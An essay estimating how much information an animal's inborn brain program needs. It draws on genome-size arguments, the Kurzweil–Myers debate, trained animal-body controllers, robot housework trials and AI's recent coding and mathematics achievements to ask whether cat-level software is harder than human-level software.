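If the genome alone determined how a newborn's brain grew, neither inborn program would have to be longer than this.

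An adult brain's wiring takes far more space to write down than the genome does. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador assumes that a human brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The same calculation for a cat's 1.2 billion neurons gives about 4.5 terabytes, or 7,500 times the cat's genome. Real neurons have more than 1,000 synapses, so both ratios are probably too low.

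The worm's genome, by contrast, has more than enough room to list every connection between its neurons. According to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, it could hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which would need at most 9 × 10^4. A mammal's genome has to contain rules instead, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which can wire a grid of any size. Any wiring the rules don't specify must come from chance or experience.

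The genome's size sets only an upper limit on the length of the inborn program. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a human's, or over 30 gigabytes, but presumably a lungfish doesn't need a longer program than a person. So the inborn programs of cats and humans could differ greatly in length, even though their upper limits are similar.

### Kurzweil's million lines

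The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses this limit to argue that people can master the brain's design. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press account of the calculation, in which the genome's roughly 800 million bytes compress to 50 million. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. Kurzweil gives other sizes for the compressed genome elsewhere, with 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

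Compression that preserves every letter leaves the genome much larger than these figures. A model described in *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* needed 1.47 bits per letter, or about 570 megabytes for the whole genome. Three other methods did better in the same benchmark, but 50 megabytes would require about 0.13 bits per letter.

A better way to shorten the genome is to leave out DNA that makes no difference to the animal. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammal species to find letters that natural selection has kept from changing. About 13% of the human genome, or roughly 100 megabytes, shows some sign of this. The 3.5% with the clearest signs comes to 25 megabytes. This method can miss DNA that became important only recently, including some that matters only in humans. Kurzweil's range still looks reasonable,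 though compression alone doesn't justify it.

### What reads the genome

Myers objects that the genome is the data and that the program is the animal's development. A brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so Kurzweil would have to simulate those interactions as well. Myers's example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's calculation. RHEB's effects depend on several other proteins, so biologists could not infer what it does from its sequence and had to learn it by experiment.

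He is right that something is missing from the count. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and a genome runs on a fertilised egg. To run it on a computer, someone would have to add a simulator:

length on a computer ≤ length of the genome + length of a simulator for the egg, its surroundings and chemistry

Nobody knows how long the simulator would be, but it may not be enormous, because the basic laws of chemistry are short and the genome already describes most of a cell's machinery. Much of the simulator would also be the same for a cat and a human. The bigger problem is speed, because it would have to grow a brain molecule by molecule before the animal could do anything. A program fast enough to control a cat might be much longer.

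Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, adds that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't limit the size of the software that runs on it. But software comes from outside the chip, as experience comes from outside the brain, so the comparison shows that the genome doesn't limit what an adult cat knows. It doesn't remove the limit on a newborn kitten. Myers also points out that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons has its own shape and connections, which the genome doesn't specify. If those differences are due to chance, a modeller can produce them with a short random number generator. If they come from experience, the program has to learn them.

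Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain's design is, and had never proposed to reverse engineer the brain from it. His argument mostly holds for that purpose. But there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would work helps very little in finding it.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to a generative model, a compact description from which a separate process can produce something much larger. In their account, that process is development. They reject both "blueprint" and "program" as descriptions of the genome.

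### Networks grown from a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck", and thinks it may help animals. A genome that can't store every connection has to store general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. For example, two species of deer mouse dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs like its biological parents.

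Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could produce a large network that works before any training. The genome was a small network that took the labels of two neurons in the large network and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, and used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this 500 times for handwritten digits.

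| Task | Size of the large network | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 numbers | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% when fully trained) |
| The same task | 636,010 numbers | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | About 1.4 million numbers | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% when fully trained) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million numbers | About 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as after training |
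| Making a simulated cheetah run | Not given | 4.9-fold | Close to its level after training |

When the researchers shuffled the digit network's connections, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. So the small network had stored more than the typical range of connection strengths.

Running is the task most like controlling a cat. Without compression, training often produced simulated cheetahs that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, because this earned about as much reward as running. The compressed networks all ran normally. They also adapted much faster to a 50% increase in gravity than the uncompressed networks, which first had to unlearn these ways of moving. This supports Zador's idea that a small genome favours general solutions.

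Other results support it less. A genome from the digit task made a network slower at learning to recognise clothes. In the photograph task, compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster. The method also copies what each trained network has learned back into its genome, which evolution cannot do directly. Finally, 4.9-fold compression is far below the 7,500-fold a cat would need if its genome had to determine every connection.

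Bigger networks may compress further. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that labels for *N* neurons need only log₂ *N* bits each, so a brain with 71 times as many neurons needs labels only about six bits longer. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in networks that had to remember a string of binary digits. Each extra digit required another module of 80 neurons. Training the connections between modules directly meant learning 6,400 more numbers per module. When a small network generated those connections, the quantity to learn stayed nearly constant up to 40 digits. If brains grow in a similar way, a human's inborn program could be little longer than a cat's. However, the modules all did almost the same job, and human thought may need parts that a cat doesn't have.

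Others have used rules closer to biology. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connections between cell types, and this produced spiking networks that could control movement without learning. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes a compact generator that produces a controller's wiring at any stage of its growth. A cat's program would need something like this if the cat had to start as a kitten.

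### The complexity brake

Even if the program is short, people may not be able to work out what it is. In 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that progress would run into a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that scientists find more variation the more closely they look at the brain, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

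AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways Allen thought human-level software could be obtained: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen's complexity brake applies most directly to the first. But an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also bears on the second. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because you also have to know how the parts work together.

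Understanding could get harder as biologists find more parts, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. With *n* kinds of part there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20,000 kinds of protein would make about 200 million pairs, and finding one more protein would add up to 20,000. Most of those pairs don't interact, but biologists still have to find out which ones do and under what conditions.

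In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book. One of them is that the brain's structure is repetitive. In a passage that Myers quotes, Kurzweil says that the cerebellum consists of a module with four types of neuron, repeated about ten billion times, so scientists need to understand the module only once. He also argues, in a passage reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, that what a brain region does is often simpler than its neurons.

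Repetition reduces how much there is to learn, but a short description doesn't guarantee quick understanding. The worm's table of connections would fit in about 11 kilobytes, yet nobody has its control program. Standard neuroscience methods also failed to explain the games processor, which has only 3,510 transistors. In both cases, the difficulty came from what the parts do together, as Allen and Greaves would expect.

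The fruit fly research supports Kurzweil more. Shiu and colleagues' successful program is about a page long, not counting the wiring map. They copied the wiring before they understood it, which avoided much of the slowdown that Allen and Greaves describe. Allen and Greaves's argument is therefore stronger against writing a cat's program than against copying it, provided that the people copying it can measure how the neurons respond.

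### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Writing the program would also take labour, and Turing (1950) estimated how much. He had in mind a program for the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He would have been surprised if it needed more than 10^9 binary digits, about half of his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so the job would take:

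10^9 / 1,000 = 1 million working days

Sixty people could finish the program in 50 years if each worked 333 days a year and they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Zador's example of deer mice suggests that an animal's brain starts with a lot of mechanism already in place.

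Turing's 10^9 binary digits are 125 megabytes, which is well below the genome's limit and close to the 100 megabytes that show signs of natural selection. The agreement is a coincidence, because his figure was for playing the imitation game "against a blind man", and he thought most of the brain's storage held visual impressions. The figure therefore leaves out much of what a cat would need to judge a jump to a shelf.

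People now write programs of this size. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line, 125 megabytes is 5 million lines, and the entire human genome would be 31 million. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has about 40 million lines, written by thousands of programmers since 1991.

### A rewrite and a proof

AI has since made the labour much cheaper. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI to translate all of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

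At that pace, 5 million lines would take about 103 days and cost $1.5 million. Turing's estimate came to 3,000 years of work by one person. So labour is no longer a serious obstacle to writing a cat's program, if somebody can say what it should do.

Bun's old code already specified what to write. Claude translated it file by file, following a guide that Sumner had prepared with Claude. A test suite then ran about 1.4 million checks on the new version on Linux. Even after that version had passed every test on every type of computer, users and developers found 19 new faults. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

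Programmers writing a cat's software would have no existing code they could read and very few tests to check their work against. Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions about the fly. The main model of a cat's hind legs relied on recordings from 13 cats on treadmills.

Turing saw why a small number of tests is a problem. He noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Similarly, a pass-or-fail test supplies at most one bit. To find a program of *L* bits by such tests alone, a programmer needs at least about:

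*L* − log₂(number of *L*-bit programs that would be good enough)

If only one program of 25 million bytes would work, finding it would take 200 million tests that each supply one bit. The real number is smaller, because many different programs could control a cat acceptably, just as many different circuits produced the lobster's rhythm. Programmers who know some biology would also need fewer tests, and a recording of a thousand neurons supplies far more than one bit. But those recordings have to come from experiments, and recording a cat's brain doesn't get easier when code costs less to write.

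The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows that AI can do more than translate. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof in November 2026 after finding it with Claude. They had no earlier proof to translate, so they had to work out what to write. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the release. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions. The second was more than 200 times shorter, so the first program that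 controls a cat might also be far longer than necessary.

But mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove since 1859, and Lean can reject a wrong step before a long proof is finished. Nobody has an exact statement of what a cat does, and von Neumann suspected that such a statement might be longer than the cat's wiring diagram. A programmer also can't check one part of a cat's program on its own unless somebody has measured what that part does in a cat.

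Some of these tests would be easy to collect. A hundred cats that each jumped once every 30 seconds for an hour a day would make a million jumps in about 83 days, and software could extract their movements from video. The resulting test suite for jumping to the laboratory's shelves would be nearly as large as Bun's. It would include jumps to a wobbling shelf only if someone had thought to install one.

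## What trained systems change in the argument

A cat that misjudges a wobbling shelf and falls off can learn from the mistake. Turing wanted a program that could learn too, so he proposed writing one that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

Turing expected the first child program to learn badly. The experimenter would teach it, see how it did, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix. Turing had tried this with a simple machine that learned from rewards and punishments. He taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

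Turing didn't think a machine needed a body to be taught. It would have no legs and might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that teaching works if pupil and teacher can communicate somehow. He was less sure what to teach first. Some people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, while others wanted to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing thought researchers should try both.

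### What people write and what training finds

Language models follow a version of this plan. People write a learner, which starts with a huge set of random numbers, its parameters. The learner reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. Its error is:

error = −log₂(probability it gave to the word that actually came next)

If the learner gave the right word a probability of 1 in 1,024, the error is 10 bits. A training procedure then changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to more text. If the learner later gives that word a probability of 1 in 4, the error is 2 bits.

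Training a model to predict the next word avoids the problem Turing saw with rewards and punishments, that each carries at most one bit. If there are 50,000 possible words, finding out which one came next can supply up to log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, and nobody has to grade the predictions.

A training program can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT has about 600 lines, not counting the software libraries it uses, and can train a small language model with 124 million parameters. At two bytes each, GPT-4's reported 1.76 trillion parameters would take up 3.5 terabytes. If the code behind it, libraries included, came to 5 million lines, it would take up 125 megabytes at Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, and the parameters would still take up about 28,000 times as much space.

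That doesn't make a language model a short program in the sense of description length. Anyone who wanted to produce the same parameters again would need more than the code:

length of the trained model ≤ length of the learner + length of its training data + length of the random choices

Most of the information in the model came from its training data, and people wrote most of that. But nobody had to state the rules the model follows. This removes von Neumann's difficulty about describing triangles, as long as somebody can supply enough examples of them. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what happened inside it, and this is true of language models.

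### A rat and a fly in simulation

Researchers have trained controllers for animal bodies in much the same way. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, filmed rats with six cameras for 607 hours and tracked 23 points on their bodies. They built a simulated rat with motors at 38 joints, then trained a network to make it move as the real rats had. The training set was 847 clips of five seconds each, about 70 minutes in all. In its basic form, the network computes:

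forces(*t*) = *f*(body(*t*), target(*t*+1), …, target(*t*+5))

Here body(*t*) is the simulated rat's posture and motion, and the targets are the postures the real rat took over the next tenth of a second. The network computes the forces that would move the simulated body to those targets, and training rewards it for matching the real rat.

The virtual rat could imitate walking, rearing and grooming that it had never trained on. Its main weakness was drift, as small errors in position added up until the body was too far out of place and the researchers had to reset it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, rebuilt the method to run on a single GPU. About 75% of their rat's runs lasted half a minute without a reset, and about 40% lasted two minutes. Most of the improvement on new movements came from the first 50 clips, or about four minutes of data.

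They also trained controllers for a fly, a stick insect, a mouse's arm and a worm. The worm needed the most practice, about 700 million simulated steps compared with 650 million for the rat, even though it only had to learn to crawl. They suggest that its 95 muscles made it hard to control. A real worm has only 302 neurons, so brain size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to train a controller for an animal's body.

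The virtual rat needs a real rat's next movements as input, so it is not a control program. It also has no eyes and never starts grooming on its own. But its neural network does resemble a rat's brain in one respect. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues recorded neurons in real rats, in the motor cortex and in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to control movement. The network's activity predicted the activity of these neurons better than any measurement of the rat's movements did. Their *Author Correction* (2025) reports that fixing a software bug raised the number of neurons from 2,092 to 3,831 and did not change this conclusion.

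The simulated fly comes closer to acting on what it sees. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) trained one network to walk, using 64 minutes of film, and another to fly, using 43 seconds. The flying network needed so little film because it starts from a fixed wingbeat and makes small corrections to it. On 56 new flight paths, its median error was 0.25 mm, less than a tenth of the fly's length. Both networks need steering commands from outside. For flight, the researchers trained another network to supply these commands based on input from two simulated eyes of 32 × 32 pixels each. The fly could then follow a winding trench without hitting the walls.

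Someone still has to set the simulated fly's flight speed and height. The researchers also locked its legs in flight and folded its wings for walking, so neither network can make it take off or land. It has no muscles, and its networks don't use a real fly's wiring. In this respect it is almost the reverse of Minnick and colleagues' fly, whose copied brain could signal that an odour was worth approaching but relied on a ready-made program to walk there.

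### Robots in strangers' homes

Real bodies are harder to control than simulated ones, but training works for them too. By 2024 ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, could climb onto boxes and jump between them using skills it had learned in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance and movement controller for a humanoid robot that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The controller learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation.

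In September 2026, Figure, a California company, tested its next system, Helix 2.5, on housework in 30 homes the robot had never entered. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed. According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, it had learned these three chores in other places, with other toys, towels and bedding. A half-made bed counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. Levi reports in the Kommersant column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

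Before learning the chores, Helix 2.5 had trained on Index, a huge collection of videos of people in their daily lives. A version trained the same way but without this stage succeeded in about 9% of trials. Most of the robot's ability to cope with an unfamiliar house therefore came from the videos.

A 56% success rate is remarkable for a robot in an unfamiliar bedroom, but far too low for a servant or a cat. If each chore succeeds or fails independently, the robot has a 0.56³, or about 18%, chance of completing three in a row. A robot that performs 100 actions a day would need to succeed at each one 99.9% of the time to avoid any failures on nine days out of ten. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* makes the same point about business use, where a robot may have to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, perhaps in a greasy kitchen.

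Companies get round this by narrowing the task or keeping a person available. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes an earlier Figure robot that moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, with extra safety barriers around it. Another company, 1X, sells a home robot whose owners can book a remote human operator for difficult jobs. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists what a robot in daily use would still have to deal with, including stairs, hot appliances, children and pets, most of which a cat deals with every day.

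### Mathematics before the cat

In the same half-year, AI translated the half-million lines of Bun in 11 days and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Much of human intellectual work has therefore come within reach of software before anyone has produced software that can do everything a cat does.

AI researchers have now made a lot of progress on reasoning and language without first building machines that can move around and survive, which is the opposite of the order Brooks expected. This is strong evidence that they didn't need to build animal-like machines first. It also counts against LeCun's claim that AI would reach the level of cats and dogs before that of people, at least if "the level of people" refers to intellectual work.

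Brooks may still have been right that the animal part is harder. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect a machine that can help with a famous proof but succeeds at making the bed only about half the time. But a simpler explanation may be that physical skill came later mainly because its training data did. People had already put an enormous amount of text online, but nobody had a comparable record of how people move and handle things. When Figure supplied one, the success rate rose about sixfold.

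The phrase "human-level" now covers intellectual and physical skill, which software can acquire separately. A person has both in one brain, so it was natural to treat them as a single level above the cat's. Software can be well above most people in intellectual skill and well below a cat in physical skill. This weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument most. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain, but nobody emulated a mathematician's brain to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their prediction about crows has held up better, since no robot has yet lived like a crow for months in unfamiliar places.

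Language models support Clark's view that much of human ability lies outside the brain, because they acquired a great deal of that ability from what people have written down. But the learner also has to be suited to the material, since kittens raised among people who talk don't learn to talk.

Some people deny that language models are close to doing the full range of human work. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, a summary of a series of posts by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, says their "book smarts" hide large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects alone. The two achievements above partly fit this view, because an engineer supervised the translation and a mathematician guided the proof. But both were long, difficult projects, and the mathematician said the AI was far ahead of him by the end.

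### Text by people who had bodies

The best answer on LeCun's side is that language models still needed an animal's abilities, and that the people who wrote their training text supplied them. Those people had all of a cat's abilities and more. Someone who writes "the cup is on the shelf" has already separated the cup from the background, recognised it from an odd angle, and judged that the shelf is holding it up. The model receives the results in six words.

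Helen Keller is a better example for this side than for Turing's. Her education shows that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing, but not that a pupil can learn without a body. She could still touch, smell and move, and she learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand.

LeCun could add that cats learn from far less experience. According to Levi, Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. A cat that is awake for ten hours a day has about 3,650 hours of experience in its first year, and Index gains that much in less than two hours. Yet a one-year-old cat moves around an unfamiliar house better than the robot does. Mathematics and programming are also unusually well suited to training, because a computer can check the results.

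This answer explains how language models could come first, but it doesn't restore the need to build an animal, because the text exists and a programmer is free to use it. The models have also gone beyond the text, which contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun may well be right about whether a machine could have become a mathematician without any text from people, but that is a different question.

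The trained bodies also depend on animals that already had the skills. The virtual rat learned from rats, the simulated fly from flies, and Figure's robot from people. In each case the training loosely copied the animal's behaviour without copying the brain that produced it. A controller for a cat's body could learn from film of cats in the same way. It would probably pick up how cats walk and jump fairly easily, but film doesn't show what the cat wanted or remembered.

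There are also signs that intellectual skill helps with physical skill, the reverse of the order Brooks had in mind. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained versions of a household robot's software without some of its usual data. Without pictures and text from the web, the robot's success rate on familiar tasks barely changed, from 83% to 82%, but on tests outside the range of its training it followed instructions 80% of the time instead of 94%. Without recordings of other robots in many other homes, it followed instructions on those tests only 33% of the time. So general knowledge helps a robot with unfamiliar instructions, but it is a poor substitute for experience of moving things.

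Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. But a robot arm can stop between brushstrokes while the system looks at the result, which a cat can't do in mid-pounce.

### A learner and a set of drives

Byrnes holds a position between building the whole animal and ignoring it. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026), he divides the mammal brain into two parts. More than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal until it has learned something. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth. It contains specific evolved instructions, such as, perhaps, "when cold, get goosebumps".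 In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares these to the rules in a company's tax software for which form to attach in which state.

The inborn part also steers the learning part by sending it rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward gaining status. Two similar learners would then learn to do very different things, just as one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports this division between inborn and learning parts, and its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many such training signals for different parts of the cortex.

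Byrnes's account explains why a mouse needs two visual systems. A dark shape that grows in the upper part of the view often means a swooping bird, and a mouse that had to learn this by experience might die first. The mouse therefore has a separate detector in the brainstem, connected directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex couldn't provide this innate response, because the genome doesn't determine which cortical neurons will come to represent the shape.

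If Byrnes is right, people who want a cat's program need to write only the learner and the drives, and the learner will pick up the rest from experience. He expects the learner to be much simpler than what it learns. It has to rely on very general regularities, such as the fact that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He thinks such a learner is more likely than a huge collection of special-purpose tricks to have discovered quantum mechanics, since nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled it.

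### Kittens, newborns and random wiring

The cats that grew up without a cortex fit this division well, because they kept most of their everyday behaviour. The kittens reared in the dark fit it too. They could strike at a moving target long before they could see fine detail, and the brainstem could have handled the strike while the cortex was still learning.

Other results from kittens fit Byrnes's claim less well. In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens with no visual experience already responded to lines at particular angles, so the cortex evidently doesn't start out random. Byrnes can reply that the cortex may begin learning before birth, from activity the nervous system generates itself, or that a few tuned cells are of no use to the kitten yet. Both replies are reasonable, but they make his claim harder to test.

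Byrnes acknowledges that clean evidence from newborns is hard to get. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or stick theirs out at anything interesting. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Even if a behaviour is real and unlearned, an experimenter has to find out which part of the brain produces it. The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a useful, unlearned behaviour that depends on the animal's cortex.

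Byrnes's most specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix their inputs in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. The whole genome has 6.2 billion bits, or about an eighth of a bit for each granule cell, so it can't list their connections. Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. If so, the cells that receive these mixtures can't use them until they have learned what each one means. The Kenyon cells in a fly's mushroom body seem to do a similar job, and their wiring differs even between genetically identical flies.

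This is good evidence for the cerebellum and the mushroom body, but weaker evidence for the cortex. A genome can hold rules for generating connections even if it can't list them. In experiments by Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues, small "genomes" containing such rules generated networks that worked quite well before any further training. Evolution might have given the cortex a similar head start. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably go further, because they think the mind contains many inborn modules.

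The virtual rat is consistent with Byrnes's view too. Its network began with random numbers, learned to control a body, and developed activity like that in a real rat's motor cortex and striatum, which he counts among the parts of the brain that learn. But an inborn circuit that did the same job might produce activity just as similar, so the resemblance is little evidence of how a real rat's brain starts out.

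Brain proportions also support a modified form of step 4 of the argument, in which a person has a bigger learner than a cat and different drives, but the same general design. According to Byrnes, the cortex and neighbouring regions make up about 87% of a human brain and 79% of a chimpanzee's, but only 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's. He infers that flexible behaviour requires a large learner.

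The inborn part of a cat's brain is small compared with the part that learns. The 22 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum are less than 2% of the total, and Byrnes would count some of those as part of the learning system. It might be possible to copy the inborn part from a brain and train the rest. But 22 million neurons is more than 150 times the number in a fly's brain, which researchers have not finished modelling.

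Human-level software might need less of this inborn part than a cat's program does. Byrnes guesses that general intelligence requires a drive for curiosity, perhaps a tendency to attend to people and language, and some signals that help organise the learner. Hunger, disgust and fear of spiders are probably unnecessary. Even the usual social instincts seem optional, since people who lack some of them can still be highly intelligent. He thinks the few necessary drives may not be hard to write, though he estimates that the whole system is roughly 5 to 25 years away.

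A programmer writing the software for a cat could not leave out as much. The program would have to make the cat get hungry, wash, defend a territory and stalk things that move, and somebody would have to find out how a cat's brainstem and hypothalamus produce each of these drives. On Byrnes's account, complete cat software could easily come after human-level software, even if both use the same kind of learner.
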